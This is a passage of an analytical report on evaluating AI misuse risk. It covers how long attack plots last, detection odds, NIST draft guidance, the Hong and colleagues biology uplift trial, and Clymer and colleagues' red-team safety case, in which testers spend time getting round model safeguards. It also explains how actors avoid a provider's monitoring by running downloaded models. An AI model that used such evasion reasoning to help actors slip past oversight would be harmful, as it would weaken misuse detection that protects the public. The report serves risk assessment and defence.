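The chance of going undetected for two years is 54% in this model. In the constant model, the second year reduced it from 54% to 29%. Most of the risk in this model comes from what the actor does, so the length of the operation matters much less.

Waiting can even make the actor safer. If a second year let it prepare each exposed step more carefully and cut the risk from 15% to 10%, its chance of staying undetected would be 65%, compared with 58% for the one-year operation. This is most likely for an actor with high stealth and a legitimate reason to be near the target, such as an employee who already has access.

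The XZ Utils operation fits this pattern, because more than two years of useful contributions gave others little reason for suspicion. An assessor who assumed a 5% chance of detection each month would have given it only about a one in four chance of staying hidden until the backdoor was released.

Differences between actors can also mislead an assessor. Suppose half of all groups are careless and have a 10% monthly chance of discovery, while the other half are careful and have a 1% chance. The average starts at 5.5%, and an assessor who used that figure throughout would expect 26% of the groups to remain undetected after two years. The correct figure is 43%, and more than nine in ten of those groups would be careful ones. The simple model is therefore most likely to fail for the patient and stealthy actors that cause the most concern.

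### Losing interest and members

An operation can also end because the people involved give up. If an actor has a 5% monthly chance of being discovered and a separate 5% monthly chance of abandoning the plan, only 29% of such operations are still going after a year, compared with 54% if discovery is the only risk.

Groups that depend on every member are especially fragile. If each of five members has a 2% chance of leaving in any month, the group has only a 30% chance of keeping all five for a year, compared with 62% for a pair. Replacing someone requires another round of recruitment and training that may take months, and the person who left still knows about the plan.

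Saajid Badat had planned to blow up an airliner with a shoe bomb at the same time as Richard Reid, who made his attempt in December 2001. Badat backed out, and British police later arrested him. His is one of only nine cases in Dahl's collection that the plotters called off themselves. Dahl notes that such cases are rare among known cases, so the figure can't show how often people lose interest.

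Some people drop out because they are impatient, and those who remain after a year may be much less likely to leave than the average recruit. If so, assuming a constant dropout rate would underestimate how many long operations survive, as would assuming a constant detection hazard.

### Hosted and downloaded AI models

An actor that uses an AI system during preparation may also be discovered through that use, depending on where the system runs. A hosted model runs on computers its provider controls, so the provider can record and review the actor's requests, within the limits of its privacy rules and how long it stores data. If the actor runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer gets no record of the requests.

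Long use of a hosted model gives the provider more to examine. A series of questions over several months may suggest a purpose even if each question looks innocent on its own. If something in the tenth month attracts attention, the provider may also be able to review the earlier conversations. The chance of being caught may therefore grow with use, though less so if the provider deletes its records quickly.

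The relevant period is the time the actor spends using the model, which may be much shorter than the preparation time. Suppose everything else carries a 5% monthly risk of discovery and use of a hosted model adds an independent 2%:

| Use of AI during a one-year operation | Chance of staying undetected |
|---|---|
| Downloaded model, run privately | 54% |
| Hosted model, first three months only | 51% |
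| Hosted model, all twelve months | 42% |

The 2% is invented, and the true figure would depend on how well the provider can recognise a harmful project among ordinary requests. An actor that needs only a few harmless-looking answers might barely raise its risk of being caught. But if a project needs help every week for a year, using a hosted model instead of a downloaded one could raise that risk a great deal.

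An actor that uses a downloaded model can still be caught in other ways. It may have to buy equipment, recruit helpers and test what it builds, and the police may find records on its computers. If it rents computing power to run the model, the rental company has at least a customer account and a payment to look at.

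## Which operations fit inside an evaluation window

An assessment that counts only new operations misses those already under way when its window opens. How many it misses depends on when operations begin and how much their lengths vary. The number can be estimated roughly from Kaplan's curve for the duration of US jihadi plots, which has a mean of 270 days.

### How much a window covers

Kaplan's formula gives S(x), the share of plots that last longer than x days, so 1 − S(x) is the share that have ended by day x. For day 180:

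S(180) = (1 + 0.00741 × 180) × e^(−0.00741 × 180) = 2.334 × 0.2635 = 0.615

About 39% of plots have therefore ended by day 180. The same calculation gives 14% by day 90 and 75% by day 365. Kaplan didn't publish these percentages, or the others in this part, but they follow from his formula.

They apply to a plot that begins on the day the window opens. A plot that begins in month nine of a one-year window has only three months left. If plots begin evenly through a window of W days, the share that also end inside it is the average of 1 − S(x) over the whole window:

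1 − [2 − (2 + μW)e^(−μW)] / (μW)

With W = 365 and μ = 0.00741, the result is 38%. If 100 plots begin and 100 end each year, then of the 100 that end in a given year, 38 began that year and 62 began earlier.

| Window | Plot begun on opening day has ended by the close | Plots begun evenly through the window that end in it | Plots ending in the window that began before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2% | 1% | 99% |
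| 90 days | 14% | 5% | 95% |
| 180 days | 39% | 16% | 84% |
| One year | 75% | 38% | 62% |
| Two years | 97% | 64% | 36% |

The plots counted as "ended" include those stopped by arrests, so the 75% is not the chance of an attack within a year, and the share of plots that could have been ready by each date is probably lower than the table's figures.

The estimate of the mean is uncertain too. The 38% would rise to 52% if the true mean were two standard errors lower, at 188 days, and fall to 28% if it were two standard errors higher, at 352 days.

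It is reasonable to assume that these plots started at an even rate. Kaplan argues that most of the plotters were disaffected individuals who acted independently, and that al-Qaeda did not coordinate their timing from abroad. The assumption would be less reasonable after an event that prompted many people to start at once.

The plots under way on opening day also tend to be longer than average, because a plot that lasts 600 days is under way on six times as many days as one that lasts 100. On Kaplan's curve, plots under way on a given day last an average of 405 days in total, compared with 270 for all plots, and have an average of 202 days left. An assessor who ignores operations already in progress therefore leaves out many of the longest ones.

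The end of a window creates a similar gap, which appears in Kaplan's data. His count of plots under way fluctuated around 2.26 for the first eight years, then fell to zero over the last two because he could include only plots that had ended by 30 June 2011. By his formula, a sample with this cut-off would include, on average, only about 1.3 of the 2.26 plots under way 180 days earlier.

### Slow operations and actors who have already started

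A short window is most likely to exclude ambitious operations, because these usually take longer, as they did in the court records that Smith and colleagues studied. Excluding slow operations can therefore leave a larger share of the harm than of the attacks out of the assessment.

Suppose there are two kinds of operation. A quick one takes two months and causes 1 unit of harm, and 20 succeed each year. A slow one takes 18 months and causes 100 units, and one succeeds every two years. An assessor who counts only operations that both begin and end inside the window would get these results:

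| Window | Harm the assessor counts | Harm that occurs in the window | Share counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.7 | 17.5 | 10% |
| One year | 16.7 | 70 | 24% |
| Three years | 131.7 | 210 | 63% |

Slow operations cause five-sevenths of the harm, but the three-month and one-year assessments contain none of them. The three-year assessment omits the slow operations that began before it started.

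Counting only operations that have not yet started causes another problem when assessing a new tool. Suppose a group is ten months into an 18-month operation when a developer releases an AI system. If the system cuts the remaining eight months to four, the group will be ready four months after the release. An assessor who assumes that every group starts on release day would place an operation that takes 18 months unaided outside a one-year window, and might not check whether the system could speed up one already in progress.

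The system can help such a group only with work that remains to be done. But some people who gave up earlier may return to their plans if the system removes the obstacle that stopped them. They may still have the money, premises or contacts they gathered, so their second attempt could take much less time than a new operation.

An assessor can avoid much of this distortion by separating the period when actors have access to the tool from the period when harm can follow. Suppose actors can use a model for one year, and new operations begin evenly through that year. On Kaplan's curve, 38% of them end within that year. If the assessor follows the same operations for another year, the figure rises to 90%. The assessor would have to count operations already under way on release day separately.

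### Why annual risk models need care

Some assessors estimate harm per year instead of asking whether one operation fits inside a window. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out such a method for AI misuse. Its basic formula is:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × harm per success

The length of an operation limits the second factor. A team that works on one operation at a time can make at most 1.33 attempts a year if each takes nine months, and at most 0.5 if each takes two years.

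Take ten groups that each make half an attempt a year, with a 20% chance of success and $40 million of harm per success. The expected harm is:

10 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $40 million = $40 million a year

If AI halved the preparation time and each group started again as soon as it finished, the number of attempts would double and so would the expected harm, even if the groups' skill and choice of targets stayed the same.

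The year in this formula is a unit of measurement, so the formula still covers a two-year operation, which a one-year window would exclude. Murray and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that limits the most serious failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 aircraft years. Regulators apply the limit without first observing an aircraft for that long.

An average rate can still mislead in the first years after a change. If all ten groups began a two-year operation on the day a model came out, there would be no attempts until the end of the second year and then ten at once, but the formula would give five a year from the start.

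Preparation time affects how well a risk model can be checked against events. Murray and colleagues argue that numerical forecasts are easier to correct, because if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and actual damage doesn't change from one year to the next, somebody can review the model. This works well for quick crimes, but when crimes take long to prepare, a first year without the predicted rise is only weak evidence that the model is wrong.

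Suppose a new tool doubled the rate at which people began plots like those in Kaplan's data, without changing how long the plots lasted. The number of plots ending each year would rise from his rate of 3.06 to only about 4.2 in the first year, a 38% increase, and to about 5.8 in the second, 90% above the original rate. Ordinary fluctuation in numbers this small could easily hide the first year's increase.

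### An annual model of cyber attacks

In December 2025, the same research group applied the method to cyber attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They built nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The attackers range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a leading state's espionage unit, and the group graded them with RAND's operational capacity categories.

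Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that had been common and that they expected AI to affect. This gave them more evidence, but it probably biases the selection towards attacks that criminals can repeat often. Two state sabotage scenarios and one espionage scenario partly offset this bias.

#### From working days to attempts per year

One scenario shows how the length of an attack enters the calculation. It concerns criminal groups of about ten people who extort money from small and medium-sized companies. Murray and colleagues estimated the work behind an average attempt:

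- Half of attempts fail after one day of one person's work.
- A quarter fail after five days.
- A quarter take ten days and may succeed.

(0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 5) + (0.25 × 10) = 4.25 person-days

Murray and colleagues rounded this up to five person-days per attempt. If six members work on attacks for five days a week, the group has 30 person-days a week, enough for six attempts. They thought a group of ten would struggle to make that many, and that members would sometimes have to wait for one another, so they halved the number to three a week. Over a year that gives a ceiling of about 150 attempts.

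The result depends heavily on those two adjustments. Without the rounding and the halving, the same inputs would allow about 367 attempts a year.

Two other calculations gave higher figures. Records of successful attacks, with an assumed 10% chance of success, implied 350 attempts a year. At the same success rate, a group that wanted one ransom payment a month would need about 400, since only 30% of successful attacks lead to payment. Murray and colleagues settled on 200 as the most likely value, with a range from 75 to 500. The most likely value is above the supposed ceiling, which shows how uncertain that ceiling is. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the capacity estimate could be wrong by a factor of about three.

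This calculation also leaves out some preparation. It counts an attempt from the moment the group tries to break into a chosen target, and it assumes the group already has members and infrastructure. A new group that spent four months getting organised would have time for only about 100 attempts in its first year, even at the full rate of 150 a year. The annual figure therefore describes established groups better than new ones.

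#### How the study estimated the effect of AI

Murray and colleagues first used past cases and published statistics to estimate each scenario's risk without useful AI, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had AI systems that could solve progressively harder tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, and BountyBench, a benchmark that uses real software weaknesses.

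Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached for the extortion scenario took part. Each gave a best guess, a highest and a lowest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their reasoning in an online workshop and then gave a second set of estimates. Researchers call this general procedure a Delphi study.

For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, produced the estimates while playing five invented experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. The model also estimated the extortion scenario so the researchers could compare its answers with those of the nine people.

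A Monte Carlo simulation then drew a value for each factor from one estimator's range, multiplied the values together and repeated the process many times. This produces a spread of possible annual losses, and the width of the spread reflects how uncertain the estimators were.

#### Results and limits

Estimated risk with the AI systems of October 2025 was higher than the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further when Murray and colleagues assumed an AI system that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

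The two exceptions, where estimated risk fell, were espionage by a leading state and extortion of large companies. The AI estimator's explanation was that existing tools might mislead or hinder attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that the estimator's ranges were often narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the average where the baseline included a small chance of very large losses. The fall is therefore poor evidence that AI makes spies less effective.

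The number of attempts per actor was not the biggest cause of change in any of the nine scenarios. The AI estimator's output cited limited infrastructure and the greater risk of police attention if a group attacked more often. The human experts disagreed about the number of attempts in the extortion scenario. Some thought AI could greatly reduce the most time-consuming technical work, while others doubted that groups would want to carry out many more attacks. Shorter preparation raises the maximum number of attempts, but groups may not use the extra capacity.

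Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, for several reasons:

- In the extortion scenario, people estimated a much larger increase in risk than the AI estimator did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Eight of the nine scenarios rest on the AI estimator alone.
- The models don't include new defences that companies might adopt in response.
- They assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards.
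- Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what an AI system can do in a real attack.

Multiplying a baseline by an expected improvement also fails for entirely new attacks. If nobody has yet attempted an operation, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and any multiple of it is still zero. The assessor has to estimate the new number directly. This problem is especially serious for long projects that become feasible only with AI.

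### How long a window an AI model needs

For a hosted model, the period of service is a natural starting point for the evaluation window. The provider can withdraw the model or return to an earlier version, and NIST lists both as possible responses to misuse. But actors can still use the advice, software and knowledge they have already gained from the model. If a provider offers a model for 18 months and the longest operation under consideration takes two years, an operation that starts just before withdrawal could cause harm 42 months after launch.

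Another possible end date is the day comparable models become freely available. NIST asks developers to measure how much risk a model adds beyond the tools actors already have, and that added risk shrinks once similar help is available elsewhere.

Suppose a hosted model is released, and a comparable model that anyone can download appears nine months later. An actor who would have waited for the downloadable model gains at most nine months from the hosted one, if the rest of the operation takes the same time either way. An actor who would have given up during those nine months gains much more, because without the hosted model there would have been no attack. To estimate the additional risk, an assessor therefore needs to know how long actors would wait, as well as when a comparable downloadable model is likely to appear.

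This approach can leave out risk that several developers create together. If each one ends its assessment when a rival's model appears, no assessment covers the harm that actors can do with all the models in circulation. Estimating total risk alongside additional risk would reveal this omission. The forecast date may also be wrong, and a developer with a commercial reason to release its model has an incentive to predict that competitors will release theirs soon.

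Released weights have no end-of-service date. NIST warns that once a developer has made them widely available, the options for preventing further sharing or modification are severely limited. The model may become less useful as better ones appear, but actors who have a copy can keep using it and may find new ways to improve it. An assessment made before release should therefore cover at least the longest preparation time considered plausible, and should allow for actors who start preparing years after release.

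No forecast for such a long period will be precise. NIST addresses this with a "margin of safety", a buffer between the risk the developer estimates before release and the risk it expects the model to pose in the real world. The margin can allow for what actors learn after release about misusing or modifying the model, and NIST recommends a larger one when the risk is more severe or less certain. NIST also suggests offering a model as a hosted service before releasing its weights. This would give the developer some evidence while it can still withdraw access, although a three-month trial would reveal little about operations that take two years.

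### Periods in guidelines and developer frameworks

Published guidance doesn't always give an evaluation window to compare with an operation's length. None of the seven objectives in NIST's draft guideline sets one in months or years. Instead, NIST asks developers to update their assessments when they learn more about real-world misuse or when changes in the wider environment make harm easier or harder to cause. It also recommends regular public reports, for example with each major version of a model.

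Reviews triggered by events can respond quickly to new information, but an actor who quietly uses the same model for two years may not trigger one. NIST calls for periodic reviews of some measures but leaves the interval to the developer.

According to Murray and colleagues, AI companies' own frameworks instead consist of capability thresholds, each with safeguards that apply once a model reaches it. Unless a company also states how long its assessment remains valid, a reader can't tell whether it considered attacks that would take two years to prepare. The three months in Magic's description of an attacker, mentioned earlier, don't settle this, because they measure how long the attacker works.

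The European Union has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, which treats four kinds of risk as systemic:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of human control over AI systems

Murray and colleagues designed their method for all four, but they have tested it most thoroughly on cyber attacks. A single window is unlikely to suit them all, because some of the criminal attacks in their cyber study take days, while Aum Shinrikyo's biological work lasted about five years.

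A rule about how often to repeat an assessment doesn't determine its window, or how far ahead it looks. A developer could review a model every six months and look two years ahead each time, or only as far as the next review. Only the two-year window could include a new operation that takes a year.

### The case for short, renewed assessments

Evidence about attackers goes out of date quickly. Murray and colleagues warn that data more than a year old may not describe current cybercrime. They cite a report that the average time criminals spent inside a victim's network before a ransomware attack fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than 24 hours in 2023. An estimate made in early 2022 and meant to hold for two years would have been badly wrong by the end. Murray and colleagues' own figure for the best available AI now describes year-old systems.

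Frequent renewal also lets a provider correct its mistakes. The provider can compare its last forecast with what happened, test new safeguards and restrict a hosted model if the risk rises. For this purpose, the forecast needs to cover only the time until the next review and the time needed to act on that review. With quarterly reviews and a month to withdraw a model, the forecast would need to cover four months.

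Short assessments miss longer operations if each one counts only operations that begin and end inside its window. On Kaplan's curve, fewer than 1% of plots that begin during a 30-day window also end in it. Repeating the assessment twelve times doesn't help, because all twelve would miss a nine-month operation. Each new assessment has to include the operations that began during earlier ones.

A risk assessment also has to count harm that occurs after the evaluation window closes. If an actor gets decisive help from a model in the third month of a four-month window and attacks a year later, withdrawing the model in month four is too late to prevent the attack. The provider can use a four-month window to decide whether to keep offering the model, but it should track the consequences of the model's use in that window for as long as the slowest relevant operation would take.

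Small risks can also accumulate across renewals. If a provider accepts a 1% chance of a serious attack each month, independently of other months, the chance is 11% over a year and 45% over five years. Someone who approves each month separately may never see the cumulative risk, so the provider needs a limit for the year or the model's whole life as well as one for the month.

The time and effort a thorough assessment takes limit how often a provider can repeat it. The nine experts in the cyber study each made 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario, and Murray and colleagues say the process takes weeks or months. A monthly cycle would have to rely on quicker updates. Their method allows this by linking risk estimates to benchmark scores, so an assessor can enter a new AI system's score without repeating the whole study. But the link can become outdated as attackers and defenders change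 their behaviour.

AI estimators would make full repeats cheaper. But in the one scenario that allowed a comparison, their estimates of quantities such as the number of actors were often lower than the human experts', by up to 70%. Monthly updates could therefore repeat the same underestimate.

For a hosted model, reassessing often still seems better than making one long forecast, provided that the assessor carries unfinished operations forward to the next review. For released weights, later reviews can improve defences and inform decisions about future models, but they can't reverse the release. The assessment made before release therefore has to consider slow operations.

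## Matching the time allowed in AI tests to the time an actor has

Developers usually have to use tests to judge how much an AI system would help with an operation that takes much longer than the tests do. They might give volunteers an afternoon with the model, or pay specialists to attack its safeguards for a few weeks. Someone willing to spend a year on an attack can make more attempts than these testers and learn from more mistakes.

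### What NIST's draft guidelines ask for

NIST's January 2025 draft guidelines address time limits most directly in an appendix on chemical and biological misuse, part of which covers uplift studies. These studies compare how people perform with and without an AI system to measure uplift, the improvement in an actor's chance, speed or scale of success that comes from using the system. When a study is meant to represent malicious use, NIST advises organisers to match the time constraints they expect the actor to face. If they have to fit a project of several weeks into a few hours, they should reduce the task or increase the time in proportion. Laboratory studies should also allow for several attempts at each task, because participants typically improve a lot after their first failures.

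NIST similarly advises developers who use red teams, which test safeguards by trying to get round them, to compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant actor. If the team has less, the developer can compensate by giving it extra resources or greater access to the model, or by dividing a complex task into pieces. The developer can account for any remaining difference in the margin of safety, which NIST says could cover the additional time, resources and knowledge that real actors may have.

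When organisers reduce a task, they can leave out a six-week wait for a delivery with little effect on the result, because waiting takes no skill. Leaving out repeated attempts matters more, because a patient actor can make more of them. Dividing the task into pieces can also give misleading results. Volunteers who are likely to complete each piece may still be unlikely to complete all of them on the first try, but an actor who can repeat the failed pieces may well finish.

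The guidelines are voluntary and still seem to be a draft. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records that the consultation closed on 15 March 2025 and lists no final version. NIST has since issued other guidance on AI testing, but that guidance covers a different problem, AI agents that break their operators' rules during training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

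To match a test to an actor's time, evaluators also need a figure for that time. RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024), a comment on the first draft, argued that developers needed more specific recommendations about threat profiles. The second draft offers three sample profiles of non-state actors, from a lone beginner to an organised group, but none includes how many weeks or months the actor has.

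### Why failure in a short test proves little

The length of a test matters most when a developer uses a model's failure on it as evidence of safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls one such argument an "inability safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In an inability safety case, the developer argues that the model lacks the capabilities that misuse would require. If the test was too short, the model may have failed only because of the time limit.

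Suppose 50 volunteers each make one attempt at a task with a model's help, and all of them fail. Statistically, the developer can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is no higher than 5.8%. But an actor with enough time for ten attempts could then have a chance as high as:

1 − (1 − 0.058)¹⁰ = 45%

The same 50 failures could therefore come from a task that no beginner can do or from one that a persistent beginner would complete almost half the time. As in the five-step project, the calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

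### An eight-week laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what a longer test can show. The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to both the internet and leading large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the process of producing a virus. They received no technical instruction from staff and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

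The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours. That gave each participant at most 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work spread over eight weeks. An actor who spent ten hours a week on a project for a year would work 520 hours, more than three times as many.

The main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates is very wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

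Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial by assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people finished than they expected. They later calculated that, because so few succeeded without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. They planned this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than one specified in advance. It suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models for eight weeks.

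#### Whether AI saved time

Hong and colleagues found a clear difference in speed on one task, growing cells in culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. They found no significant difference in time for the core sequence or the other individual tasks.

The researchers measured the six-day difference using restricted mean survival time, which counts people who never succeed as if they had taken until the end of the study. If one person finishes on day 20 and another never finishes a 56-day study, their average is 38 days. A group can therefore have a lower average because its members work faster or because more of them finish. In this task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, so the six days probably reflect both faster work and more people finishing.

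The early stages also show that a quick start may not save time. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups asked for the correct materials at similar rates. A test that stopped at the first request would have shown the AI group's faster start but not the similar rates of correct requests.

Participants also had less than eight weeks for some of the work. Hong and colleagues released the tasks at different times, and participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could begin the last task in the core sequence. Someone who succeeded at cell culture in the final week had very little time left for that last task, however capable they were.

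### What a fixed end date hides

A final pass rate doesn't distinguish a person who is one step from finishing from a person who never got started. A plot of the share of people who have finished by each day is more useful. If this curve is still rising when the study ends, the end date is cutting off successes, but if it has been flat for weeks, a little more time would probably change nothing. Hong and colleagues published such curves for every task and suggested that future studies might need to last longer.

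The researchers also divided four of the tasks into steps and recorded how far each person got. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of people completed the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. The exception was the final step of one task. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated a probability between 81% and 96% for each of the four tasks that AI helped people get further.

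Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible, but the trial ended too soon to test it. AI may instead have moved people more quickly towards an obstacle that it couldn't help them pass. The effect of extra time depends on where in the project the AI helps.

Two invented AI systems show the difference:

- The first gives early help. Beginners need two weeks to get started with it and four weeks without it. After that, everyone has a 10% chance of success each week.
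- The second gives late help. Everyone needs ten weeks to get started. After that, the weekly chance of success is 10% with the system and 5% without it.

| Test ends after | Early help: with AI | Early help: without AI | Late help: with AI | Late help: without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 47% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| 26 weeks | 92% | 90% | 81% | 56% |
| 52 weeks | 99% | 99% | 99% | 88% |

An eight-week test would detect the early help but miss the late help, while a 26-week test would detect the late help but find almost no benefit from the early help. If the actor gives up after eight weeks, the early help is the danger, and a year-long test would make it look harmless. A longer test is therefore better only if the actor has that long, or if the researchers report results at several dates along the way.

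#### People who leave the study

A fixed schedule also affects how researchers count people who stop coming. In their main analysis, Hong and colleagues counted the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference.

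The second comparison may be closer to what a persistent actor could achieve, because such an actor would keep attending. Comparisons of this kind can mislead if AI affects who stays, for instance by encouraging weaker participants to continue. That seems less of a concern here, since 64 people from each group met the attendance requirement. Among these participants, the researchers found no significant difference on the other tasks.

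Between weeks two and eight of the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. A questionnaire-based study that ended in week two would have made the AI look more useful.

#### Earlier and longer studies

Before this trial, public studies mostly tested how well people could plan or find information. Hong and colleagues put a 2024 study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND in this category. Such a study can show whether AI improves a written plan, but not how many attempts the practical work would take. The few published hands-on studies were mostly very small or short. Hong and colleagues describe their own as the largest and longest randomised trial of AI help for beginners doing complex biological tasks in a physical laboratory.

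Running such trials for a year would be expensive. The 153 participants attended an average of 37 sessions, which comes to about 22,600 hours of paid work. A year at the same pace would require more than six times as many hours, and people willing to stay that long.

New models also come out during a long trial, which dates its results. Hong and colleagues added new models as companies released them, but one arrived about two weeks before the trial ended and another only four days before. They published their results six months later. A year-long trial would give better evidence about persistence, but the models it tested might be well out of date by the time anyone read the results.

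NIST suggests ways to combine slow tests with quick ones. An organisation that runs a yearly laboratory study could use the results to design automated tests of the abilities that mattered most. It could also compare a new model with an older one that has already had a long study. If the older model gave people substantial help and the new one does much worse on relevant questions, the developer has some reason to think the new one is less dangerous.

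This comparison is less reassuring when the new model does better. If an older model gave little help in an eight-week trial, a more capable successor might still give a lot. Quick tests can also exaggerate the benefit. Hong and colleagues point out that the models in their trial had done well on biology benchmarks but helped beginners only modestly.

### How volunteers differ from real actors

Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials to choose from. The trial left out acquisition and laboratory setup. It also simplified some tasks and had participants do the steps separately instead of carrying one project through from beginning to end. A real actor would need extra time for all of this, and would have to do it without attracting attention. The trial could therefore overstate what beginners would achieve in eight weeks on their own.

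The organisers also removed an obstacle that would have stopped some people. Participants had to reach a minimum standard in a basic skill before moving on, but those who hadn't reached it by day ten could continue anyway, whereas an actor outside a study couldn't proceed without a skill the project needs.

Other conditions made the work harder than it would be for a real actor. Participants couldn't study between sessions, ask anyone for help or post questions online. Nobody could have more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory skills. Some real actors would have relevant training or contacts, and conviction might motivate them more than hourly pay and a completion bonus motivated the participants. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

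Supplying equipment in a trial raises the success rate of both groups, with and without AI, so it distorts the rates more than the comparison between them. But leaving out a whole phase can distort the comparison as well. A trial that supplied everything would miss some of AI's benefit if AI were especially helpful with planning and acquisition, and would overstate AI's effect on the complete operation if AI were useless in those phases.

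Studies that pay volunteers to attend on a fixed schedule cannot show how long people would keep trying on their own. This matters because AI might make actors willing to persist for longer, as well as shorten the preparation they need. Someone who would have given up after a month may continue for six if the model keeps suggesting a next step. NIST notes that a model's help could make a complex process seem more manageable, and recommends measuring changes in participants' confidence and motivation.

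NIST also recommends looking closely at the strongest performers, who may pose a significant risk even when the average improvement is small. The same reasoning applies to the most persistent performers, since a patient minority can account for most successful attacks.

### Red-team hours and the time to respond

Tests of safeguards also need to match the time an actor has, because a safeguard that holds for a week may fail in the third month. Clymer and colleagues make time the central measurement in their example safety case for a hypothetical developer. Each member of a red team tries to get useful answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). The developer then plots how many requests each member has fulfilled against the time they have spent.

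Account bans would interrupt this exercise, so testers continue after an offence that would have got them banned. Instead, the developer adds a time penalty based on a separate test of how long a banned user would need to regain access. The developer also combines the testers' curves and extends them past the end of the test.

To turn these curves into a risk estimate, Clymer and colleagues treat safeguards as a delay. Let r be the number of requests an actor needs the model to answer, Q the number it would make per day without safeguards, and E the time it spends getting round them. If p is the chance of success after a given time, then:

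p(with safeguards, after r/Q + E) = p(without safeguards, after r/Q)

Without safeguards, an actor that needs 60 answers and gets two a day would take 30 days. If getting around the safeguards takes another 45 days, the actor reaches the same chance of success after 75 days.

The effect depends on how long actors are willing to continue. In the earlier example, ten of the 100 people would spend a year and the rest six months or less. Suppose the example's success rates apply to a model without safeguards, and getting round the safeguards takes six months before useful work can begin. The ten most patient people then have six months for useful work and a 5% chance of success each, while the others have no time left. The expected number of successes falls from 4 to 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

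That improvement depends on the six-month figure. If the red team worked for three weeks without finding a way through, the developer would know only that these testers needed more than three weeks. Any longer estimate would come from extrapolating the curve. Clymer and colleagues recognise that this is difficult, and prefer tests that continue throughout the model's deployment.

Skilled testers can partly make up for a short test. In the example, the testers are on average more competent than the beginners they represent, and the developer pays them well for success. An hour of their work may therefore match many hours of a beginner's. It is hard to know how many, and the comparison would fail if finding a weakness depended on luck or on an unusual idea that the testers didn't have.

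After a model is released, the number of people testing it also matters. A million users who each spend one minute testing its limits put in almost 16,700 hours, compared with 4,000 hours for a hundred specialists who each work for 40. Most of the users would mean no harm, but if one of them published a working method, an actor could use it without the skill or patience to discover it. Clymer and colleagues therefore let the red team keep working for months after release and use whatever other people have made public.

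#### One month to respond

The hypothetical developer allows itself a month to correct a problem by improving the safeguards or restricting access. To see whether that is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. In the simulation, attempts begin at random dates, and actors who are partway through an attempt when the safeguards fail keep their progress and then advance as fast as they would with an unprotected model.

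With the example's settings, the estimated risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because the actors still had to do the rest of the work even though the model now answered everything. A one-month response would leave two months to spare if it started immediately, but it would come too late if the developer took ten weeks to discover the failure.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so the three months shouldn't be used as a general allowance. They chose the one-month response time arbitrarily, and the simulation assumes that news of the failure doesn't prompt more people to start. The method also suits only slow routes to harm. If a few days of unrestricted access were enough to cause large-scale harm, the developer would respond too late, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

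### Computing budgets for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps with little or no human help, so the time its human user has may not be the main limit on a test. Evaluators have to set a stopping point, perhaps a number of steps, hours or dollars. NIST notes that extra computing resources can allow a model to reason for longer or make more attempts. It advises developers to account for any gap between their own effort to get good performance from a model and the resources an actor could apply.

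Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of completing a task in one run, each run costs $20, and the runs succeed or fail independently:

| Runs | Cost | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 2% |
| 10 | $200 | 18% |
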